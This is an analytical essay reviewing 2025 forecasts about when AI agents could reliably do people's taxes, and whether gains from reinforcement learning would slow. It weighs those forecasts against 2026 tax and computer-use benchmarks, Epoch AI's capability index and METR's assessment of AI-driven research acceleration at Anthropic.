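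Kwa's alternative model drops time horizons and uses 8 adjustable numbers instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. If AI can do a fraction f of the work and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). Kwa guessed that AI could do a quarter to a half of the work in January 2026, which implies a speed-up factor of 1.33 to 2. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Kwa considered the exact date unreliable and doubted that the model could be tested on past data, because AI did little of this work before 2025.

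## The 2025 dispute over reliable computer use by the end of 2026

AI 2027 treated computer use as an early step toward automated research. In May 2025, the month after its publication, two Anthropic researchers and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued about how soon an agent could do a person's taxes.

### What Douglas and Bricken predicted

Sholto Douglas worked on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, and Trenton Bricken studied what happens inside neural networks. In Patel's podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, both agreed to make predictions that listeners could check a year later.

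Douglas expected that by May 2026 an agent could apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, and that booking flights would be solved. For taxes, he expected an agent to be able to search someone's email, click through TurboTax and fill in the boxes, but he thought it might well miss something and didn't expect it to earn "a high degree of trust".

Patel then asked about the end of 2026. Douglas was sure that agents would by then reliably fill in receipts for company expense reports. Doing someone's taxes from start to finish was harder, because the agent would have to go through an inbox, find the hotel bookings and decide whether champagne was a business expense. Douglas said only that agents could do it if someone cared enough to train a model on the tax code. He expected agents to notice which items they were unsure about and ask the user.

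Patel complained that a forecast with such a condition wasn't a real prediction, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an AI company has a 50% chance of making the effort, and the effort has a 90% chance of succeeding. The chance of a working tax agent is then 45%. If no such agent appears, the probability that nobody tried rises from 50% to 91%, so its absence is very weak evidence about whether effort would have been enough.

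Douglas made a similar reservation about computer use in general. He said it might lag far behind programming in May 2026 because companies had put all their people on programming. But he thought this unlikely, and said he would be "extremely surprised" if agents weren't at least weakly robust by then.

### Why they expected it so soon

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had recently produced expert performance in competitive programming and mathematics. Douglas saw no fundamental difference between those fields and computer use. Models could already see a screen, locate objects in an image and reason about difficult ideas. The remaining difficulty was that reliable checks are slightly harder to set up for computer tasks.

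He blamed the gap between programming and computer use mostly on priorities. He said companies worked on programming first because it was more valuable and easier to check. Researchers also preferred problems that impressed them personally, and they respected a model for beating them at a mathematics contest but not at spreadsheets. Douglas guessed that one person working for a month could automate the kind of tax preparation that involves searching email and filling in forms.

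Patel wondered whether computer use was instead at the stage language models had been at in 2007, when researchers trained one on two trillion tokens but lacked the techniques to make it very useful. Douglas replied that computer use was similar to programming, where the training already worked. Earlier in the interview, he had also said that pretrained models can do some basic tasks, so reinforcement learning has some successes to reward from the start.

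### Two later dates

In June, Patel (2025) bet against the forecast in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He made the forecast stronger than Douglas had by leaving out the condition that someone had to care. In Patel's version, a user would be able to say "Go do my taxes" by the end of 2026, and the agent would collect the receipts, email people for invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form.

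Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do this for his small business as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2, and an agent that could do the tax job to GPT-4, which came four years after GPT-2. The same interval would put such an agent in 2029, but he thought more computing power and more researchers might bring it sooner. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no agent that could handle a week-long project from start to finish.

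Andrej Karpathy, who had led World of Bits at OpenAI, was more cautious still. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 interview with Patel, he responded to talk of 2025 as the year of agents by saying he preferred "the decade of agents". He compared an agent to an employee or intern and said nobody would hire one yet because it lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told it. His ten-year estimate was an intuition, formed after about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI.

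Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, noticed that Karpathy was using a stricter definition than his own, so both could be right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was far too long unless Karpathy meant something close to full artificial general intelligence. Like Douglas, he thought people could quickly fix many of the gaps in computer use if they put in the work.

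### Do long tasks make training too slow?

Patel's first objection was that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right. Screenshots also take more computation to process than text. He reasoned that progress should slow down if each rollout takes longer and uses more computation.

Agents turned out to need much less time than people. In April 2026, the data company micro1 had three leading models prepare complete federal tax returns from source documents. According to micro1's *Realm*, the fastest model took 6.1 minutes per return and the slowest 15.4. If a developer updates the model only after a batch of attempts has finished, 15-minute attempts allow 96 updates a day, compared with 12 for two-hour attempts. The developer can also base each update on thousands of attempts run in parallel.

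Work on a screen takes longer. OpenAI's simulated time for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 was about 40 minutes per task, which would allow 36 updates a day. It can also be expensive. The Remote Labor Index allowed up to $50 or $150 per freelance project, depending on the model, so a thousand attempts at one project could cost up to $50,000 or $150,000. A developer pays less to run its own model, but still has a good reason to train mostly on shorter tasks. Bricken expected models to get around the problem as people do, by practising the difficult parts of a long job separately.

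The OSWorld results suggest that computer use improved about as fast as programming. If long rollouts had seriously slowed progress in computer use, it should have improved more slowly.

Karpathy's related complaint was that a model learns little from each attempt. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three get the right answer. Training then reinforces every step of those three, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only one number.

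A tax return can provide more feedback than that, because it has a correct value for every line. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detail helps. Models turned tax forms into a computer program and then corrected it using sample returns. GPT-5.5's first program got 17.5% of new returns for 2025 right. General feedback on its errors raised this to 37.5%, while feedback that identified the faulty lines raised it to 95%. But on returns for 2024, general feedback worked better, mainly because the program corrected with line-specific feedback got the refund line wrong. On the 2025 returns, Claude models also did better with general feedback. These results are mixed, and they are only indirect evidence about Karpathy's complaint because the models were correcting programs, not being trained.

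### Is there enough to learn from?

Patel's second objection was that the internet has an enormous amount of text for pretraining but no comparable record of people using software. He quoted a comparison from Mechanize, a company that writes about automating work, which argued that training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would have failed for lack of data, even with enough computing power.

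Companies responded by building training environments for computer use, each consisting of a program or website, a set of tasks and automatic checks of the results. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies building environments to teach models to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel. The SCALECUA project showed that software can also generate tasks and their checks.

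Recorded demonstrations are harder to produce in bulk. DeepMind's 2022 agent needed about 6,300 hours of them for 104 miniature tasks. Bricken pointed out that people need demonstrations too, since someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a video of someone using it. Unlike that first-time user, a pretrained model has already been trained on the software's manual.

Patel had considered that models might write millions of practice programs for themselves, but he doubted that developers could get this working quickly. His third objection was that even simple ideas take a long time to perfect. He cited the two years between GPT-4 and o1, although the first version of o1 came after 18 months. Computer use moved faster, and models without an elaborate scaffold passed the human baseline on OSWorld ten months after his essay. The lack of data didn't prevent rapid progress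 on short tasks.

By December, Patel saw the environments as evidence for his side. He argued that people don't rehearse every program they might need, so if models were about to learn on the job, teaching them Excel in advance would be pointless. Commercial incentives weaken this argument, because a company that can sell a spreadsheet agent this year has a reason to train one even if it expects a better way of learning in three years. But if agents depend on rehearsal, their scores on familiar software will overestimate how well they handle an accounting program that only a few firms use.

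### Learning on the job

Patel's deeper doubt was whether agents could improve with experience. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with tasks for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the results five out of ten, and they didn't get better. A human editor gradually learns what Patel likes, whereas a model may pick this up during a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends.

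Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He argued that no notes would be good enough. He had seen the same problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which condenses long sessions into summaries. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had made together because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

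Karpathy thought that people turn the day's experiences into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent. He suggested that each user might eventually have a small set of personal adjustments to the model's weights. Douglas agreed that it would be better for models to learn on the job, and expected this to begin within a year or two. But he thought it was an open question whether a good model with written notes would be enough.

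Written notes like the ones Patel's saxophone students pass on do seem to be enough for some procedures. In June 2026, an Indian security specialist published the instructions he had used to file his tax return with Claude, which Business Today reproduced in *'Felt like a CA sitting next to me'* (2026). He told the agent never to click "File Now", because that would lose the draft, and never to type a web address, because the site would log it out. He also explained what to do after a timeout. A government website behaves much the same way each time, so a page of warnings can cover most of what goes wrong.

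A program can also preserve what a model has worked out. Once Han and colleagues had a correct tax program, ordinary software could run it on any number of returns without a model interpreting the rules again. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz argued more broadly that people can get far more out of existing models by building around their abilities instead of expecting them to fit into a human job.

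Neither method captures an owner's unspoken habits, such as which dinners count as business. Storing more text also wouldn't solve the whole problem, because an agent has to follow its notes, and on OSWorld 2.0 agents forgot requirements from the start of the same task. Patel's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of an AI employee than against forecasts of an AI that prepares taxes, because most tax rules are already written down.

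### What agents can do with a tax return

Douglas said in the podcast that nobody had built a test for taxes like the ones for programming. Two months later, researchers released one. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) divides tax preparation into collecting documents, entering the information and calculating the tax, and tests only the calculation. The best models of July 2025 got fewer than a third of the returns right, even though these were simplified federal returns.

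| Test | What the agent receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TaxCalcBench, July 2025 | All the necessary information | Best model: under a third of returns correct |
| micro1, April 2026 | Source documents | Three models: about 23% of checks on final amounts passed |
| Han and colleagues, October 2026 | All the necessary information | GPT-6: 38% of returns correct alone, 66% with web search, 100% with a tested program |

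The models in micro1's test passed about half of the checks on copying a figure to the right line, 40% of those on intermediate sums and 23% of those on final amounts. An early mistake can make every later figure wrong. Chatbots did badly in the 2026 filing season for the same reason. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* reports that the New York Times gave four chatbots eight fictional cases with all the necessary forms, and their answers were wrong by more than $2,000 on average. Even so, an Adobe poll cited in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* found that 26% of respondents were using AI for their returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

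By October 2026, the calculation was nearly solved for models that wrote a program first. Han and colleagues had a model write one small function for each line of a form, run the functions on sample returns, and rewrite any that gave a wrong value. The finished program had more than 10,000 lines. The version GPT-6 wrote then got every return right in a separate set written by accountants. Judging from the percentages, the direct and program-based methods were tested on slightly different numbers of returns, but that can't explain the large gap between their scores.

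A program can get a perfect score on a small test and still contain mistakes. GPT-6's program also got all 51 returns for 2024 right, but a program that fails on 5% of returns would get a perfect score about 7% of the time. When the researchers checked 50 functions from Claude Opus 5.5's program against a human-written one, they proved 43 equivalent. Six of the other seven contained errors by Claude. In the seventh, the error was in the human-written program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

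All of these tests give the agent the facts. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, comes closer to Patel's job because the agent has to find out what is missing. The agent gets official guidance, an empty workbook and part of the information. It can question a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. An accountant reviewed all 55 fictional cases. Claude Opus 5.5 got every important field right in 64.0% of cases, the best result on that measure. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8%, which is an easier standard because an agent can reach the correct refund and still leave an error elsewhere in the return.

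TaxLab doesn't require an agent to log in to websites, search a real inbox or wait three days for an invoice. Some products do operate tax software. In March, TaxGPT (2026) announced an agent that reads a client's documents, opens the accountant's tax program in a browser, enters the data and flags anything that needs judgment. An accountant then signs off. TaxGPT says this cuts the time for a first draft by 90%, but the figure is the company's own. In June, Gaetano (2026) reported in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* on another agent that is said to do nearly all the preparation of an individual return.

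Larger firms have kept people involved as well. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes an agent that gives professionals at accounting firms a better starting point for their review. For the coming season, Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, uses agents to read documents and look for deductions, but leaves the calculation to conventional software with fixed rules. This is a sensible division of labour, given how much better models did with a program than without one. Intuit's customers can also pay for an expert to review and sign the return.

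Agents have also reportedly filed real tax returns unaided. LatestLY's *Income Tax Return Filed Using Anthropic Claude Desktop App* (2026) describes an Indian user whose agent read his salary documents, noticed a discrepancy, recovered from timeouts and submitted the form. The story is weak evidence, because Business Today attributes nearly the same words to a different person and describes Claude as writing a guide to the process. India's simplest return for salaried workers is also much less work than an American business's taxes.

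### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming agents do nearly a day of a junior engineer's work | May 2026 | Correct on METR's tasks, at a 50% success rate |
| Agents apply three effects in Photoshop | May 2026 | Probably correct, judging by OSWorld scores, which include image editing |
| Flight booking is solved | May 2026 | Too strong: agents could do similar jobs, but not every time |
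| Agents attempt taxes but can't be trusted with them | May 2026 | Correct |
| Agents reliably fill in expense receipts | End of 2026 | Doubtful for complicated claims |
| Agents notice what they are unsure of and ask | End of 2026 | Partly correct |
| Agents reliably do the whole tax job, if someone cares | End of 2026 | Not reliable yet, but the condition makes this hard to grade |
| Patel: even odds of a complete tax agent for a small business | 2028 | Open |
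| Karpathy: about a decade to make agents work like employees | About 2035 | Open |

Whether booking flights counts as solved depends on how reliable an agent must be. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated OSWorld tasks in spring 2026, even their best agent completed only about three-fifths of them on every attempt, and a traveller would want more reliability than that before giving an agent a credit card. The evidence on expense claims is similar. OSWorld 2.0 includes a complicated expense claim, and even the best agent left more than half of that benchmark's workflows unfinished. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 often guessed when they should have asked, whereas the TaxLab results imply that agents sometimes do ask for missing facts.

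Douglas was right that computer use would improve quickly once companies worked on it, and Patel, who raised objections about data and slow rollouts, underestimated how fast AI would master short tasks. But Douglas's guess of one month's work for one person now looks far too low. Several companies have put much more work than that into tax agents and still want an accountant to check the result. The leading AI companies haven't disclosed how much they have trained their models on tax law, so there is no direct way to check whether Douglas's condition has been met.

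Patel's own date looks reasonable. Suppose that by the end of 2026, agents can complete half of the computer tasks that take a person 1.6 hours, a level they were approaching in September. Reaching the same success rate on tasks that take a 40-hour week would require about 4.6 doublings (log₂(40/1.6)). Agents would get there in the summer of 2028 if each doubling took four months, or in the autumn of 2029 if it took seven. Even then they would succeed only half the time, a lower standard than a competent manager's.

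Karpathy's description of what agents lack has held up unevenly. In 2025, he found coding agents of little use for an unusual program he was writing. A year later, OpenAI's research staff typically said they would rather lose colleagues than their coding agents, but Epoch AI still found no model that met its standard for an employee.

His best argument for a long wait came from self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla for five years. He had taken a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, yet driverless cars were still rare a decade later. He attributed the delay to a "march of nines," in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

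At that rate, agents would become reliable at taxes sooner than his decade suggests. An agent that gets every important field right in 64% of cases fails in 36%. Cutting failures to 1% is a 36-fold improvement, or about 1.6 nines, which would take two and a half to four years, until 2029 or 2030. A change of method can also skip some of this gradual improvement, as when GPT-6 went from 66% of returns correct to 100% by writing a program. There is no such shortcut yet for collecting the documents, because each client keeps them in different places and some exist only in another person's inbox.

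## Forecasts that gains from reinforcement learning would slow

Douglas expected fast progress on computer use because reinforcement learning had already produced fast progress in programming and mathematics. In May 2025, the month of his interview, Epoch AI asked how long such gains could continue. Developers were increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning far faster than their total training budgets. That growth would have to slow, perhaps within a year, and progress might slow with it. If so, forecasts that extended the fast trend of 2024 and 2025 to 2027 would be too high.

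### The catch-up argument

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* starts from a chart that OpenAI presented with its o3 model. OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, almost certainly counting only reinforcement learning, and o3 came four months after o1. Total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning compute can grow faster than the total for a while, but not once it makes up most of the total.

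Suppose reinforcement learning starts as a share s of the largest training budget. It grows by a factor of r each year, and the budget grows by a factor of g. After t years, reinforcement learning uses s × r^t and the budget is g^t, both measured against today's budget. The two are equal when

t = ln(1/s) / (ln r − ln g)

Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of total training compute, and the total grows fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months (1,000-fold a year), it reaches the size of the total in about ten months. If it grows only tenfold a year, that takes about five years.

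| Share at the start | Growing 10-fold a year | Growing 100-fold a year | Growing 1,000-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5 years | 2.1 years | 15 months |
| 1% | 5 years | 17 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 9 months | 5 months |

The growth rate matters more than the starting share, estimates of which varied widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full details of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for R1 took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the share at 3.75% for a sister model, R1-Zero. The share was under 1% for one Nvidia model and under 0.01% for a small Microsoft model, but both had first learned from examples written by other reasoning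 models.

The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations in total, so R1's reinforcement learning used at most 0.6% as many. From there, reinforcement learning would take about 11 months to catch up at the fast rate.

Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* had earlier used the same facts to predict a speed-up, arguing that results should improve quickly while companies raised their spending from such a low level. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were moving towards hundreds of millions. On this argument, progress would be unusually fast at first and then slow down.

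A slowdown in early 2026 would greatly lower a forecast for 2027. In April 2025, o3 had a time horizon of about two hours. If horizons double every four months during the catch-up and every seven months after it, a ten-month catch-up would lead to a horizon of about 100 hours in December 2027, or two and a half working weeks. If the catch-up lasted through 2027, the horizon would reach about 500 hours, or three months of work. This would happen if reinforcement learning grew only tenfold a year, because it wouldn't catch up until 2030.

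In early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that horizons would return to the old seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending. It also pointed out that a temporary boost has a permanent effect. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months, a gain that would take two more years at the slower rate.

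Epoch AI said only that progress "may" slow. Developers might run out of suitable training problems even sooner. But most of the gains so far might have come from better data and algorithms, and those could continue after compute growth slowed.

### How little a model learns from each attempt

Toby Ord, who had modelled agents' failures using a half-life, gave a different reason to expect diminishing gains. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compared how much information a model receives under each training method.

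During pretraining, a model sees the correct token after each prediction. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Most text is partly predictable, so Ord estimated that a token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, and that result carries at most one bit. Reinforcement learning then supplies at most about 1/30,000 as much information per token as pretraining.

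Reinforcement learning provides even less information per token on longer tasks. Ord guessed that o3 wrote about a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would reduce the information per token by another factor of 100. Karpathy made the same point without numbers when he complained that reinforcement learning is like learning through a straw.

A pass-or-fail result carries less than one bit when the model can nearly always predict it. If the chance of success is p, the average information is

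H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The information from each attempt is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks therefore learns about a twelfth as much per attempt as one that completes half. Ord noted that this could make it hard to train models to the reliability that many practical uses need, and unsupervised computer use is one of them.

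He also listed reasons to discount the argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb everything in either kind of training. Reinforcement learning can give partial credit. Learning whether a solution worked is also usually more valuable than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Ord thought the main effect would be on how broadly models improved. Pretraining made models better at thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, whereas reinforcement learning has tended to produce narrow skills. DeepMind had hoped that its game-playing system would carry skills from one Atari game to the next, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, an agent trained on popular office programs will improve less on obscure ones, and its benchmark scores will overstate how widely it can be used.

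### What extra training buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much additional computation raises scores. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, a hundredfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the computation o1 used while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate on the first chart, going from 20% to 80% through training would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart covering o1 and o3 showed a similar rate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as training computation increased 10,000-fold.

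Such poor returns didn't matter while the training was cheap. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% of the cost of pretraining to 10%, the total training cost rises by 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had already scaled reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their training costs. He expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Further progress would come mostly from running models for longer on each task, which adds to the cost of every use.

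The evidence for these rates is thin. It comes mainly from OpenAI's models on one kind of exam, and OpenAI left the numbers off some of the charts' axes. The curves also can't show what happens when developers change the training method.

Khatri and colleagues studied recipes directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems, had the model attempt each of those 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted its average pass rate to an S-shaped curve:

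R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs with ScaleRL, the researchers' preferred recipe, B was about 2. At that value, ten times C_mid brings 99% of the possible gain, so the next tenfold increase adds less than 1%.

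For the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. ScaleRL's ceiling was a pass rate of 61%, and repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points. Some recipes that did better early on had lower ceilings, so a developer relying on a short experiment could choose the wrong one.

However, the ceiling applied only to one model and one way of training it. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. With an older recipe, just using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Developers who keep making changes like these can keep making fast gains, even though each training run levels off. Khatri and colleagues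 left tests of agents that act over many steps for later work, so their results don't establish a ceiling for computer use.

A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reported that training runs usually end before the levelling-off. Until then, a simpler rule fits about as well: each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Both rules reliably predicted mathematics results up to twice the computation used for the fit, but were less reliable for programming and planning. When the computation used for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months, it doubled in about five weeks, so a forecaster could rely on the rules only about that far ahead.

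Under the simpler rule, the yearly gain is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, so going from 1,000-fold to fourfold growth cuts the gain to ln 4 / ln 1,000, or about a fifth, of its earlier size. Progress should therefore have slowed markedly after the catch-up unless something else made up the difference.

### Sutskever on the end of an age of scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued more broadly in a November 2025 interview with Patel that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He called 2012 to 2020 the first age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could rely on a known recipe. He thought the age of scaling was ending because pretraining was running out of data, and he didn't believe that a hundred times more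 scale would transform everything.

Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, partly because they can tell how the drive is going. Most models get a score only at the end of a task. Sutskever expected developers to add a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether an attempt is going well. If it shows after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, training can discourage that approach without waiting for the end. He thought this would reduce the computation needed but would not fix poor generalization.

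Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view, because an age of research suits a company with less computing power. His company had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever replied that larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects.

Sutskever clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Higher benchmark scores in 2026 therefore don't refute him. A better test is whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar accounting program as quickly as a new employee, which the benchmarks described so far don't measure.

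### What could replace the early gains

Better training tasks can help a model learn more from each attempt. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of 27 checkpoints per workflow. If a similar training task reported each checkpoint separately, one attempt could supply up to 27 bits of feedback instead of one. Ord doubted that models could use more than a few of these bits, and 27 bits spread over a million tokens is still very little compared with pretraining. But the feedback would at least concern the steps that an office agent gets wrong.

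Data may also be less of a limit than it seemed. In its study of trends to 2030, Epoch AI argued that reasoning models can generate much of their own training material, so compute can keep growing even though the supply of human data grows slowly. It named large-scale automation of research as one of the most credible reasons that progress could depart from the trend.

Pretraining could also improve again. Sutskever mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for Gemini, though he was relying on what people said online. The ScaleRL results suggest that better pretraining would produce a model that starts out stronger and can also gain more from reinforcement learning.

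The third possibility is that AI speeds up the research itself. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

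Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. They answered quickly, and faster individuals don't make the whole company proportionally faster, because experiments still take time and computing power.

That bottleneck is central to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which models algorithmic progress as

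dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the computation available for experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of computation would then also halve the rate of algorithmic progress in the long run, so better algorithms couldn't keep the trend going. But for simplicity the model leaves out research labour, which AI assistants add to. If METR is right about Anthropic, this simplification was no longer reasonable by 2026.

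### Progress did not slow in 2026

The simplest check is Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, which covers the periods before and after the expected slowdown. The best score on the index was 136.6 in September 2024 (o1-mini), 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). It rose at 14.8 points a year between the first two dates and 14.9 points a year between the last two.

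If reinforcement learning had caught up ten months after o3, the slowdown would have begun in February 2026, when the best score was 156.2. If the record had then risen by 6 points a year, as it did with the earlier, non-reasoning models, it would have been about 158 in June and 161 in mid-November. The actual June score was four points higher, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to the website Globaia. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds new results, but GPT-4's score had moved by about four points since September, much less than the 13-point gap in November.

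Two signs had seemed to point to a slowdown. Early in 2026, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower growth after o3. In Epoch AI's data, no model released between early June and mid-August beat Fable 5. Both signs were weak, because a few releases can easily fall below a trend by chance. Even if the index had returned to its old pace straight after Fable 5, the best score would have stayed inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval until December.

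Progress on the measures that matter most for computer use didn't slow either. OSWorld scores kept rising until they neared the ceiling, and METR's November measurements showed a doubling time of about 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored higher than its predecessor on OSWorld 2.0 in about half the simulated time. This is some evidence against Ord's expectation that further gains would mostly require longer thinking, though simulated time isn't the same as computation.

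Whether reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining in computation is harder to establish. The best public evidence that it had at one company is a chart from xAI, which suggested that Grok 4 used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite at that point by November 2025. Sutskever said that month that companies now used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but his source was again talk online. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report's summary, METR saw Anthropic's figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute by area. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and no breakdown is public.

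There are two possible explanations for the failed prediction. Reinforcement learning may have grown to fill the budget on schedule while other improvements drove progress. Or it may have grown more slowly than the jump from o1 to o3 suggested, so the easy gains lasted longer. Even growing a hundredfold a year from a 1% share in spring 2025, it would have caught up only in autumn 2026, and any slowdown would hardly be visible yet. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, given the xAI chart and METR's findings, but the second would mean that the slowdown is still coming in 2027.

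### A temporary boost or a lasting trend

Reasoning models brought an initial jump and then faster gains, but why the gains stayed fast is hard to tell. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure of progress, ranging from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to early data, tested it on later results, and repeated the process with more data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the measures that had accelerated, but several curves with continuous acceleration did nearly as well. Although these curves fit past results similarly, their forecasts for 2027 differ widely.

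Within the same few months, companies also used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and users could pay for longer thinking. The timing doesn't clearly identify any of these changes as the cause of the acceleration. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first o1. Epoch AI had also traced o1's gain to a new technique rather than to much more computation.

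A series of temporary boosts can also produce a straight line on the index. Suppose the new technique supplied most of the gain in late 2024, cheap reinforcement learning in 2025, and larger models and AI research assistants in 2026. The line would look the same as if it had a single lasting cause, but it would continue only if another source of gains arrived in time. Expecting one to arrive repeats Aschenbrenner's assumption about pretraining, which has held so far.

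Anthropic's recent acceleration raises the same problem. METR measured it on the company's version of the index, and Globaia reports that the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its competitors, as Naam suggests, or other companies' older models may have been better tuned to the benchmarks. METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

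In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argued that unreleased models, which outsiders can't examine, rule out this reading because their scores continue the steeper climb.

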